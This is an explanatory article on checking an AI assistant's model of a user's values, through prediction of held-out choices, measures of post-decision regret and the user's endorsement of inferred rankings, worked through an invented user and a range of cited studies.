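# Checking a model of a user's values against later choices, regret and reflective endorsement

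## What a value model is, and three ways to check it

A value model is an AI system's representation of what one person cares about and how that person trades those things off. It might be a short list of weights, a written profile, or something encoded in the parameters of a neural network. An assistant with a value model of its user could estimate that she will give up some privacy for the company of friends but almost none for a discount. Anyone who builds or relies on such a model needs to check whether it is right about her. The three main ways are to test its predictions on choices that were not used to build it, look for regret after decisions, and ask her to endorse or correct what the system has inferred.

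Software that only answers questions can manage without a value model because the user reads each answer and discards the bad ones. An agent that acts alone makes choices the user doesn't review first. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of what people post about the agent OpenClaw, describes how users usually configure the agent, let it run the task without them, and check the outcome afterwards. During the task, the agent meets choices that nobody foresaw. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, imagine an assistant that answers email while its user is away. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The user has always refused such requests, so the assistant, which knows the precedents but not the reason behind them, refuses too. This is the wrong decision because, in a case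 this serious, the user would have put care for the student above the rule.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) points out that handing everyday tasks to an agent often means giving it personal information. A user may accept a use of her data in one part of her life and be alarmed by the same use in another, so a single setting for "how private this user is" isn't enough. The assistant needs some idea of what she would trade privacy for, and in which parts of her life.

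### Values, preferences and beliefs

Dana, an invented user, is deciding whether to share her location with an app that her friends use to find one another. She values both her privacy and her friends' company. She believes that only the people on her list can see where she is. Tonight she prefers sharing to not sharing. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) defines a value as what someone deems important, a belief as what she takes to be true, and a preference as what she selects over something else. If Dana learns that the app sells location data, she may stop sharing even though her values haven't changed. A system that saw only the change in behaviour could wrongly infer that she had come to care more about privacy.

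Values are also more general than preferences. Yun and colleagues follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. Hegemann and colleagues use "goals" more narrowly, for the concrete ends someone pursues in a particular task, and place them between values and preferences. They warn that an observer cannot always tell which value produced a goal.

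AI alignment research often leaves values undefined. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 much-cited alignment papers and judged that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Their annotators agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values, so the 79% is better read as "most" than as a precise figure. A preference only ranks options, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that it doesn't record why the person holds it. Dana might have tapped "share" out of affection, to avoid seeming cold, or because the button was large. When her employer asks for her location next week, her assistant will need to know which reason it was.

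Preferences can be revealed, meaning that an observer infers them from someone's choices, or stated, meaning that the person reports them in words or ratings. Economists have worked with revealed preference since Paul Samuelson pioneered the method in 1938. It is attractive for AI because behaviour is plentiful and systems can record it without asking people anything. Gabriel (2020) cautions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that choices are informative only about situations people actually meet, which leaves out most emergencies, and that people sometimes choose what harms them, out of ignorance or addiction.

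In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of someone's actions, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. They name five conditions that can make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. A location setting can easily meet several of these conditions. It may be on by default, its policy is long, and the user has the fun tonight while any harm may be years away.

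### The logistic choice formula

The simplest formal value model gives each option a score on each attribute the person cares about, and gives the person a weight for each attribute. Write x_A and x_B for the scores of options A and B, and w for the weights. The probability that she picks B over A is then

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(x_B − x_A)))

where the dot means: multiply each score difference by its weight and add up the results. If the two options have equal totals, the probability is one half. Each further point in B's favour multiplies the odds of B by about 2.7.

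Dana's two options score as follows, out of ten.

| Option | Privacy | Pleasure | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Do not share | 8 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose Dana's weights are 0.5 for privacy, 0.3 for pleasure and 0.2 for security. Sharing totals 4.4 and not sharing 6.1, so the model predicts that she will not share, with probability 0.85. If the weights on privacy and pleasure are swapped, sharing totals 5.6 and not sharing 5.1, and the model predicts that she will share, with probability 0.62. With the weight on security held at 0.2, the prediction changes at a privacy weight of about 0.35, so a fairly small error in the weights can lead an assistant to do the opposite of what Dana would have done.

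The economist Daniel McFadden developed this kind of analysis in the 1970s, according to the Nobel Prize's *Daniel L. McFadden* page, and his work helped to predict how many people would use public transport. In Access Magazine he recalls drawing on earlier work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. AI researchers use a more general form of the formula, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls Boltzmann rationality. In this form, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β, the "rationality parameter", sets how reliably the person picks what she values most. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best option. Dana's formula is the case of two options with β set to 1. At β = 3, the pleasure-first weights would give a 0.82 probability of sharing instead of 0.62.

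*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) shows that estimating the weights in a model of this type amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the options' scores. The same paper allows for people who compare options only on the attributes where the options differ most. For example, if Dana ignores security, where her options differ by one point, her pleasure-first probability of sharing rises from 0.62 to 0.67. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) applies the formula to an AI system that learns a weight vector from a user's choices between pairs of trajectories, or courses of behaviour.

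The arithmetic depends on two assumptions. The first is that a person or program has rated each action accurately, for example by giving sharing a 2 on privacy. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ValuePilot*, trained a neural network to produce such ratings. It rates household actions from −1 to +1 on six dimensions, including curiosity, security and fairness, and a second module combines the ratings with importance weights that each person supplies. If the ratings are inaccurate, correct weights will not make the prediction reliable.

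Adding up weighted scores also assumes that Dana's values always trade off against each other at some rate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this. Someone choosing between a free country where she risks poverty and a prosperous one with no political freedom may find neither better without finding them equal, which a single total for each country cannot express.

### Three tests, three questions

One check is whether the model can predict what Dana will do. Its builder fits it to some of her real choices, then compares its predictions with others that were held out while it was being built. The highest score one can expect depends on her retest agreement, which is how often she gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 40 people and 11 household scenarios. Their program's top-ranked action was also the participant's first choice 46% of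 the time, compared with 32% when the program ignored the person's own weights, so the weights did carry information about individuals. But the participants were ranking actions on a questionnaire, and they had been told to be guided by the priorities they had just stated. The result therefore shows that people's stated rankings fit their stated priorities fairly well, but it is weak evidence about what they do at home.

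One way to check the model is to see whether the person regrets her decision, meaning that she later judges she should have chosen otherwise. (In machine learning, "regret" also has a technical sense, a shortfall from the best available result, which need not involve any feeling.) For example, the morning after Dana shares her location, we can ask her whether she would do it again. This check can catch a fault in the model that testing its predictions cannot. If Dana regularly acts against her own interests, a model that predicts her choices perfectly will also predict her mistakes, and an assistant acting on it will make them for her. Beshears and colleagues describe this as a gap between revealed and normative preferences.

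To check whether Dana accepts its account of her values, the system shows her its inferred ranking, say pleasure first, then privacy, then security, and invites her to accept or correct it. This test is meant to measure reflective endorsement, which is accepting a value, ranking or choice as one's own after informed thought about it. Yun and colleagues tried something close to this with 20 people who had texted a chatbot over a month. In a two-hour interview, each participant judged what an AI system had inferred from those chats about their values. Thirteen ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values, but someone could believe that about AI in general while rejecting several parts of their own profile.

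### Why there is no answer key

A programmer can test an image classifier by running it on photographs that people have already labelled "cat" or "dog" and counting the errors. Gabriel makes the general point that labelled data lets a human evaluate a model's performance. Some labels are wrong, but a second person can correct them by looking at the same photographs. Dana's weights can't be inspected this way, and even she can only examine them by asking herself questions much like the ones a researcher would ask.

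Her behaviour does not settle what she values either. Gabriel cites a problem that Ng and Russell named "degeneracy" in 2000, which is that any observed behaviour is the best possible under many different reward functions. Narrowing these down requires assumptions about how rational the person is, which behaviour alone cannot supply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add, citing a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann, that even favouring simple explanations does not rule out the possibility that people routinely act against their own preferences.

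There may also be no fixed set of weights to find. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that when a choice is hard because the values at stake share no common scale, the person has no preference to infer from the data, though she will still act and a system will still record what she does. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) holds that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, which would include interaction with the assistant. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that values and preferences are not necessarily stable or easy to elicit.

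Whoever scores a value model has to choose the ground truth, the standard that will count as correct. Luo and colleagues used the participants' own rankings of actions as ground truth. They could have used what the participants later did, or what they were later glad to have done. Philosophers who disagree about what a person's values are would disagree about which standard to prefer, though the choice hardly matters when all the standards give the same result.

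### Where Dana's answers part ways

The three checks give different results for Dana. On ten evenings she faces the same decision, with the same scores as before, and she shares her location on seven of them. She regrets four of those seven decisions. When someone asks her what matters most, she says privacy comes first.

Judged by her choices, the privacy-first weights fail badly, because they put the chance of sharing at 0.15 and she shared seven times in ten. If security stays at 0.2, weights of about 0.27 for privacy and 0.53 for pleasure reproduce her record exactly. But an assistant that used those weights and turned sharing on for her on the same seven evenings would have done something she came to regret on four of them. If she saw that its profile of her gave pleasure nearly twice the weight of privacy, she would presumably say the profile was wrong.

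More arithmetic can't decide between these accounts of Dana either. If we keep the privacy-first weights but set β to −0.5, so that she tends to choose against her own ranking, the formula again gives a 0.70 probability of sharing. Dana may like company more than she admits, or she may care most about privacy and keep failing to act on it. Both accounts fit her ten evenings equally well, but the assistant has to set the switch tonight, and the two accounts call for opposite settings.

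## Predicting choices the model has not seen

Suppose the builder of a model of Dana's values has a record of how she decided on forty requests for her location, and sets some of those decisions aside to test the model. A score of 80% may be good or poor, depending on which decisions the builder set aside and how well a much simpler method would have predicted them.

### Which choices to set aside

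The most common method, a split by item, is to withhold a random sample of decisions, say ten of Dana's forty. This test is easy because the builder still has Dana's other thirty decisions, from the same months and about the same sort of request. If the app asked Dana twice in one evening and the builder withheld only one of those decisions, the model could predict it correctly by copying the other.

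A split by person holds out all the decisions of some people, to test whether a method developed on one group works for someone new. A split by time keeps the latest decisions for the test. This matches an assistant's real position, since it can only use past decisions to predict later ones, whereas a random split may use Dana's decisions in June to predict what she did in May. In a split by context, the builder might fit the model to requests from Dana's friends and test it on a request from her employer.

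Splitting by time matters most for people whose answers shift. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The 404 participants analyzed completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons within two weeks. The researchers trained a small neural network on one session from each participant and tracked its errors in later sessions. Among the 153 least consistent participants, errors rose with the number of questions since training for three of the four sessions used for training. The rise was smaller for everyone else. These results are a reason to test a model on the latest choices rather than a random sample, though hypothetical questions over two weeks can't show how quickly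 a model of someone's daily decisions goes out of date.

### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Accuracy is the share of held-out choices in which the person took the option the model rated more likely. It does not depend on how much more likely the model rated that option. For example, Dana shared her location on seven of her ten evenings. Each row below is a model that assigns its own fixed probability of sharing to every evening.

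| Predicted probability of sharing | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (privacy-first weights) | 30% | 1.38 |
| 0.62 (pleasure-first weights) | 70% | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 1.39 |

Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what Dana actually did. Lower is better, and a model that gives both options a probability of one half scores 0.69. Three of the models have the same accuracy because all three predict sharing every time. But the one that gives sharing a probability of 0.99 scores 4.6 on each of the three evenings when Dana declined, so its log loss is worse than that of the privacy-first model, which was usually wrong.

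A model is calibrated if the things it rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The 0.70 model is perfectly calibrated on this record, but it doesn't distinguish one evening from another. A better model would stay calibrated while giving high probabilities on some evenings and low ones on others.

Calibration is useful because an agent can act when a prediction is confident and ask the user when it isn't. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied what influences people's decisions to let an AI agent access their data, and trained a model to predict those decisions. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time on its high-confidence predictions. How many permission questions an agent could spare the user this way depends on how many requests get high-confidence predictions.

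The model of Wu and colleagues was right 85.1% of the time when it had a user's past decisions and 66.9% of the time without them. They found that people's decisions in a given context tend to resemble other people's, so the model can predict many choices without knowing the individual. The user's own history adds the other 18 points, and most of that gain may come from the first few examples, since between one and four examples from a user raised accuracy by 10.8%.

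### What a score has to beat

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common answer. If nine people in ten refuse to give a torch app their location, this baseline is right 90% of the time without using any information about Dana. A stronger baseline uses her demographics, such as age, gender and education. A third gives the model another user's profile instead of hers, to test whether the profile's content matters or any profile would improve the score.

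Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) ran several of these controls side by side in *VISTA*. Their system compresses a person's survey answers into a profile of 32 numbers and uses it to predict answers it hasn't seen. They tested it on respondents from the United States and Britain in the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on subjects such as religion, politics and immigration. The 848 test respondents were new to the system, which received about 130 answers from each and predicted 78.9% of their other answers correctly. Accuracy fell to 72.7% with an average profile in place of the respondent's own, and to 70.2% with another respondent's profile.

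The respondent's own profile scored 8.7 points higher than another person's profile and 6.2 points higher than the average profile. The first gain is larger because a stranger's profile makes predictions worse by pulling them towards the stranger, so the second is the better estimate of how much knowing this particular person improves predictions. Both gains are averages that include many questions on which nearly everybody agrees. On contested questions (for a yes-or-no item, roughly those where the majority was below 71%), the respondent's own profile scored 71.1% and the average profile 58.7%.

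Xu and colleagues then used the 32 numbers to steer a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by adding a vector computed from them to the model's internal activations. The steered model scored 64.9% with the respondent's own profile, 63.3% with the average profile and 62.6% with another person's. The order is the same as before, so the steering carries information about the individual. However, all three scores are well below the 72.7% that the original predictor reached on the same questions with an average profile. Comparing only the right and wrong profiles would not have revealed this gap.

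Results also differ depending on whether a person holds the common view. In PrimeX, a dataset of Americans' opinions about medicine, science and risk and their general beliefs about the world, respondents disagreed with the majority in 38% of their answers. The steered model predicted 24.4% of these correctly, up from about 13% with an average profile. On the other 62%, its accuracy fell by 3.7 points because steering sometimes changed a correct majority prediction to a wrong one. Overall accuracy rose by 2.0 points. Always predicting the most common answer would get none of the minority answers right, so 24.4% is an improvement. But the steered model was still wrong on about three-quarters of them, and these are the questions for which an assistant most needs a model of the individual.

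PrimeX also includes a split by context. When the only evidence was a respondent's answers to 18 abstract statements, such as whether the world is a safe place, the 32-number predictor beat another person's profile by 2.0 points in predicting concrete opinions. General beliefs therefore helped only a little in predicting specific opinions.

### Two hours of interview per person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected far more information about each person. An AI voice interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, following an existing sociological interview script and adding its own follow-up questions. Participants then answered the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a widely used American survey of attitudes and circumstances, completed a personality inventory, and played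 economic games for real money. They repeated these measures two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) different kinds of personal material about each participant and instructed it to answer as that person would.

They also fine-tuned a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, by training it further on other participants' answers to the same questions it would have to predict. The table gives accuracy on 150 GSS questions. The last two columns, computed from the published accuracies, restate the results on two other scales.

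| Method | Accuracy | As a share of retest agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned, demographics only | 62.2% | 78% | 14% |
| Fine-tuned, interview and survey | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
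| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The simulation's score is 92% of the participants' own consistency (72.8 divided by 79.5), but giving everybody the most common answer already scores 75% on that scale. The last column therefore measures improvement over the most common answer, which scores 20.2 points below the participants' own consistency. The interview and survey together close 13.5 of those points, or 67%. Measured from random guessing, which has a raw score of 35%, the figure would be 85%. The 67% is the best measure of how much the system learned about individuals, because the other two figures also include knowledge of what Americans in general think.

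A language model given a person's demographics (age, gender, race and politics) predicts their answers only about one point better than using the same answer for everyone. In a further check with 200 participants, Park and colleagues compared each simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics matched the generic one on 75% of questions and the actual person on only 61%. Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the generic one on 64% and the person on 73%. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the need for personal material either, since a fine-tuned model given only demographics scored 62.2%.

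Less than two hours of conversation might be enough. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so most of the useful information was in what people reported rather than how they phrased it. Similarly, by choosing survey questions one at a time, Xu and colleagues' system got 94% of the benefit of the full World Values Survey questionnaire from about eight questions.

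None of this establishes that the simulations contain a model of the participants' values. Park and colleagues withheld the questions to be predicted and dropped those that overlapped with the interview script, but they estimate that the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten scored questions and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Their example is a participant who mentions being enrolled in school. The model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job, and so no supervisor, and correctly answer a survey question about supervisors without knowing what the student cares about.

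### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

It is tempting to treat 79.5% as the highest score any model could reach, since it seems odd that a program should predict people better than they predict themselves. But a model can exceed retest agreement without doing anything strange. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each time someone asks, Dana gives her usual answer with probability q, regardless of what she said before. She agrees with herself if she gives her usual answer twice, which has probability q², or the other answer twice, which has probability (1 − q)². Her retest agreement is therefore

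q² + (1 − q)²

If her two answers to the same question agree 80% of the time, the probability q that she gives her usual answer is about 0.89. A model that always predicts her usual answer will then be right about 89% of the time, nine points more often than she agrees with herself. The model scores higher because its prediction is fixed, so only one answer can be unusual instead of two.

The best possible model can beat her agreement with herself by nine points only if she wavers equally on every question. She might instead be certain about 60% of the questions and toss a coin on the others. Her agreement would still be 0.80 (0.6 plus half of 0.4), and the best possible model would be right 80% of the time. So if her agreement on yes-or-no questions is 0.80, the best possible model could be right anywhere from 80% to 89% of the time. A builder who has only one agreement figure for the whole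 questionnaire can't tell where in that range the maximum falls.

GSS questions often have more than two answers, but similar arithmetic applies, and an agreement of 79.5% allows for a maximum of up to about 89%. If the maximum were that high, the interview and survey together would have closed 45% of the gap rather than 67%. People who remember and repeat their earlier answers also raise the agreement, while people who change their minds within the two weeks lower it.

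With simulated users, researchers can calculate the highest possible accuracy instead of estimating it. One of the VISTA datasets consists of invented diners, each with a known taste for spicy and vegetarian food, who choose between dishes with a fixed amount of randomness. A method given their exact tastes could predict only 66% of their choices. The system scored 62.5%, which is close to that limit, even though it looks low for a choice between two dishes.

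*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring q directly in real people. Participants in this earlier, smaller study of kidney decisions saw the same comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with the patients and their features reordered to make repeats harder to recognise. The paper defines stability as the share of times a participant chose the patient they chose more often. In the larger of its two experiments, with 52 participants, stability was about 99% for comparisons on which nearly everyone agreed and between 86% and 88% for three that divided people. Only five participants never changed an answer.

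These figures can't be compared directly with the 79.5%. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give the same answer on two random occasions only 76% of the time. Stability also slightly overestimates q, since over twenty repeats a person who answered by tossing a coin would show a stability of about 59% rather than 50%.

Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights with the logistic formula and found that participants changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar totals. In the three divisive comparisons, participants also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. The wavering was therefore not random carelessness, and it makes a person's weights harder to learn. Dana's predicted decision changes at a privacy weight of about 0.35. Close choices would best show which side of that point her weight is on, but she would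 answer them least consistently.

In the same experiment, the researchers fitted separate models to different sessions of one participant, and these agreed on 80% of all possible comparisons. Models of different participants agreed on 73%. This small gap probably understates how distinctive people are, because each single-session model was fitted to at most 60 answers, while the models of different people used all their sessions. When the researchers generated answers from a rule that never varied, models fitted to different sessions still agreed on only 89%, so some of the apparent inconsistency between a person's sessions comes from fitting models to so few answers.

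### From survey answers to decisions

Most of these results concern what people say in answer to questions, but an assistant has to predict what they will do. The economic games in Park and colleagues' study come closest to testing that. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between the predicted and the actual choice, so lower is better.

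Demographics alone gave an error of 0.27. Adding the interview and survey gave 0.29, a difference too small to mean anything. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave 0.28. Participants who played again two weeks later differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21, so there was limited room for improvement, but two hours of interview did not improve the predictions. The fine-tuned models reached 0.24 and 0.25, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

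The same interviews and surveys did improve predictions of how people describe their own personality, though not of how they divide money. The correlation between predicted and actual trait scores rose from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86, compared with 0.95 when participants retook the test themselves. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to predict how people divide money to what they call hyper-rationality. The simulated players stayed closer than real ones to the choice that earns the most, and adding personal material didn't change this. Another language model might not have this fault, but it would still face a difficulty that Xu and colleagues point out: psychologists have found only modest correlations between people's values and their behaviour, and general values predict everyday behaviour less well than values tied to a specific context.

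ValuePilot, the household program of Luo and colleagues, instead starts with importance scores that participants supply themselves, and uses an explicit formula to combine the values. It correctly predicted a participant's first choice 46% of the time. GPT-5, a much larger general-purpose model, did so 38% of the time when given the same scores, definitions of the values, and two other people's rankings as examples.

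ValuePilot scored 73% on the similarity of whole rankings, compared with 69% for GPT-5 and 61% for ValuePilot without the personal importance scores. The measure averages the overlap between the two rankings' top action, top two, top three and so on. The full lists always overlap completely, so even a random order scores 55% on average for ten actions and 60% for five. Relative to that baseline, the importance scores account for most of ValuePilot's success, but it is still less than halfway from a random ranking to a perfect one.

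### Right predictions, wrong values

A model can pass every version of this test and still misrepresent what someone cares about. Suppose the more private option was also more secure, by the same margin, in all forty of Dana's recorded decisions. Then we can learn only the sum of her weights on privacy and security from the data. A model with weights of 0.5 for privacy and 0.2 for security makes the same predictions for these decisions as one with 0.2 and 0.5, so testing the models on held-out decisions from the forty can't show which is right.

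Then Dana's landlord offers her a doorbell camera. Suppose accepting it scores 3 on privacy and 8 on security, refusing it scores 8 on privacy and 3 on security, and both score the same on pleasure. The formula gives a 0.82 probability that she will refuse if privacy has the larger weight, and the same probability that she will accept if security does.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model predicts a user's choices from the user's values or from surface features. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 past decisions by an invented user, and in each one a value and a surface feature go together. For example, the user might always choose an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is just and writes informally. The researchers then swap the surface features in a new decision, so that the tool that avoids harm writes informally and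 the just one writes formally, and the model predicts which the user will pick. The generalisation rate is the share of these predictions that follow the value; chance would give 0.5.

The values came from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and from Schwartz's values that concern other people. The decisions came from eight areas of life, including healthcare, finance and education. On average, nine models predicted that the user would keep the value and abandon the style only 30% of the time, and every model was below chance. Forty examples worked no better than five. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 33%, and having them reason step by step first lowered it to 25%. All nine belong to the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families, which newer models have replaced, so the 30% average may not hold for current systems.

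How far 0.30 counts as failure is also debatable. The past decisions fit a preference for formal writing just as well as a preference for avoiding harm, and some users do choose by style. Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that predicting from the value isn't always reasonable, and that a perfect link between value and style is a worst case. They ran three checks with human participants. In one, people judged whether a pair of options reflected a deep value or a shallow preference, and were right 90% of the time for the benchmark's surface features. In another, people learned which value a user preferred, and in 91% of 200 trials they predicted that she would choose the option expressing it. In the last, people matched options to the values and features the options were meant to express, with 98% accuracy over 210 trials.

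These checks show that the values are recognisable in the text and that people find it natural to choose by them. But none of the checks asked people to infer an unnamed value from a list of choices, as the models had to. The models did well once the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so the hard part is inferring the value, and people might find that hard too. A human score on the full task would show how much of the 0.30 comes from a weakness of language models and how much from ambiguity in the evidence.

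A model can score well on a random sample of a user's decisions without having learned her values. If one of her values and her taste in style favor the same option in 95% of her decisions, a model that has learned only her taste in style will score about 95%. Its errors will all fall in the remaining 5%, where she has to give up one for the other. To find them, a builder has to look for held-out choices in which considerations that usually agree conflict, or ask the user to make such choices.

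### When the predicted choice was a mistake

Better splits and harder cases can show that a model has the wrong explanation for Dana's choices, but not that a choice was wrong, because this test counts whatever she did as the correct answer. If she shares her location one evening and regrets it afterwards, a model that predicted sharing is marked correct, and one that predicted she would keep it private is marked wrong.

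The kidney studies illustrate how little choices alone reveal about why a person's answers change. In the larger experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, participants had to confirm each decision, and for the repeated comparisons they went back less than 2% of the time. Wrong button presses therefore don't explain why they departed from their own usual answer about one time in eight on the divisive comparisons. Keswani and colleagues noticed that many of their more consistent participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired. A model should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which occurred from records of choices alone.

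A held-out choice can be a poor standard in other ways too. A user may later revoke a permission she granted, or revise her choices once she sees that they conflict. The assistant may also have suggested some of her choices.

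## What regret after a decision can and cannot reveal

Dana shares her location on Friday evening and regrets it the next morning. Her regret may mean that her privacy got too little weight in the decision. But she could also regret it because of a chance meeting, or because she has just read that the app sells location data. Neither would mean that anyone had misjudged what she values.

### Regret as a calculation

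In its technical sense, regret is the gap between what a decision would bring on average and what the best available decision would have brought. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, built it into a model of how people compare two short stretches of behaviour, such as two routes for a delivery van. Researchers who train AI systems on such comparisons had usually assumed that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward, meaning a higher total of points for the events along the way. Knox and colleagues proposed that people prefer the stretch with the smaller mistakes. For an action a in a situation s,

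regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

Here V*(s) is the expected total reward from acting optimally starting at s, and Q*(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a first and acting optimally after that. The best available action has a regret of zero. The regret of a stretch is the sum of the regrets of its actions, and a logistic formula like Dana's turns the difference between two stretches' regrets into the probability that a person prefers one stretch to the other.

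Suppose one car is speeding towards a brick wall, while another has escaped a crash with only a scrape. The first car has lost no points so far, so it scores better when we count reward. The second scores better under the regret formula, because its driver did the best thing possible in a bad situation.

The formula also excludes luck. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can take 0 for certain or toss a coin to win 11 or lose 10. The toss is worth 0.5 on average, so tossing has a regret of zero even if the agent loses 10, and refusing has a regret of 0.5. If the prize drops to 9, the toss is worth −0.5 on average, and tossing has a regret of 0.5 even if the agent wins. Most people would be sorry after losing the good bet and pleased after winning the bad one.

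Knox and colleagues tested their model on 1,812 preferences from 50 people who compared routes for a van on a grid. Its log loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the model that counts reward and 0.69 for guessing. People therefore seem to care where a route leads as well as what it earns on the way. But the result of every move was certain, so the experiment can't show whether people ignore luck when they judge decisions. The researchers had also taught participants what each event was worth in dollars, and did not measure how anyone felt about a decision afterwards.

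Technical regret can't check Dana's weights either, because the calculation starts from them. With the privacy-first weights, she has a technical regret of 1.7 (6.1 minus 4.4) every time she shares, even if the evening is pleasant, while the weights that reproduce her record give a regret of zero for the same choice. To find out which weights are hers, someone has to ask her or watch what she does next.

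### Measuring felt regret

The simplest way to measure felt regret is to ask people about it. In *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined* (Fernandez-Duque and Landers, 2008), students arranged household products by price in two different orders and bet on one of them for a chance to win $10. A computer then told some of them that the order they had rejected was correct, and told others that both were wrong. The students marked their regret on a 225-millimetre line. Those who had rejected the supposedly correct order averaged 146 millimetres, while those told that both were wrong averaged 66, although choosing the other order would not have helped them. At least part of that 66 is probably disappointment at losing, which some researchers say a direct question cannot separate from regret.

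Medical researchers often use the Decision Regret Scale, which OHRI's *Decision Regret Scale* page describes as a measure of distress or remorse after a healthcare decision. A patient rates five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* explains that a researcher subtracts 1 from each rating, multiplies by 25, reverses the second and fourth scores, and averages all five to get a result from 0 (no regret) to 100. If Dana used the scale for Friday's decision, her answers might look like this.

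| Statement | Dana's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | 4 (disagree) | 75 |
| I regret the choice that was made | 2 (agree) | 75 |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | 3 (neither) | 50 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | 5 (strongly disagree) | 0 |
| The decision was a wise one | 4 (disagree) | 75 |

Her score is 55. Forgetting to reverse the two negative statements is an easy mistake that can change the score a lot. The scoring instructions in PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions* omit both the reversal and the division by five, so someone with no regret would score 200 on a scale that should end at 100.

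Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, gave the five statements to four groups of patients. Answers were consistent across the statements (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.81 to 0.92). Patients with more regret were less satisfied with their decision, had felt more conflict over it, and rated their quality of life somewhat lower. The scale therefore measures something coherent, but it covers more than whether the choice suited the patient's values. The statement about harm, for instance, is about the result. The scale has no standard cut-off for regret, though researchers commonly treat scores above 25 as important, according to *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*.

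The PhenX Toolkit advises using the scale for one distinct decision rather than a continuing process, so the scale would suit Dana's decision on Friday better than a location setting she leaves on for months. For a setting like that, a builder could look at behaviour instead, such as whether she returns a purchase, undoes an action or revokes a permission. Software can record such actions without interrupting her, but they are hard to interpret. Dana may turn sharing off because she has got home, or leave it on because she has forgotten about it.

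### Four causes of regret

A person can regret a decision because of bad luck, a false belief, the wrong value weights, or a change in their values. A follow-up question can help distinguish these causes.

| Cause | What happened to Dana | Question to ask | If she says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | She knew a friend might pass on her location, thought it unlikely, and it happened | Did you judge the risk about right, and would you take it again? | Leave the model alone |
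| False belief | She thought only her friends could see where she was, but the app was selling the data | Was something already true on Friday that would have changed your decision if you had known it? | Correct the facts |
| Wrong weights | She knew the facts, but the decision gave her privacy too little weight | Leaving aside how it turned out, did the decision undervalue something that already mattered to you? | Correct the weights |
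| Changed values | She has come to care more about privacy since Friday | Did the decision fit what mattered to you then, but not what matters to you now? | Update the model |

Regret is direct evidence against the value model only when it comes from wrong weights. If Dana had a false belief, sharing should have scored lower than 2 on privacy, but her weight on privacy may be correct. If her values changed, the model was right about her on Friday and is now out of date.

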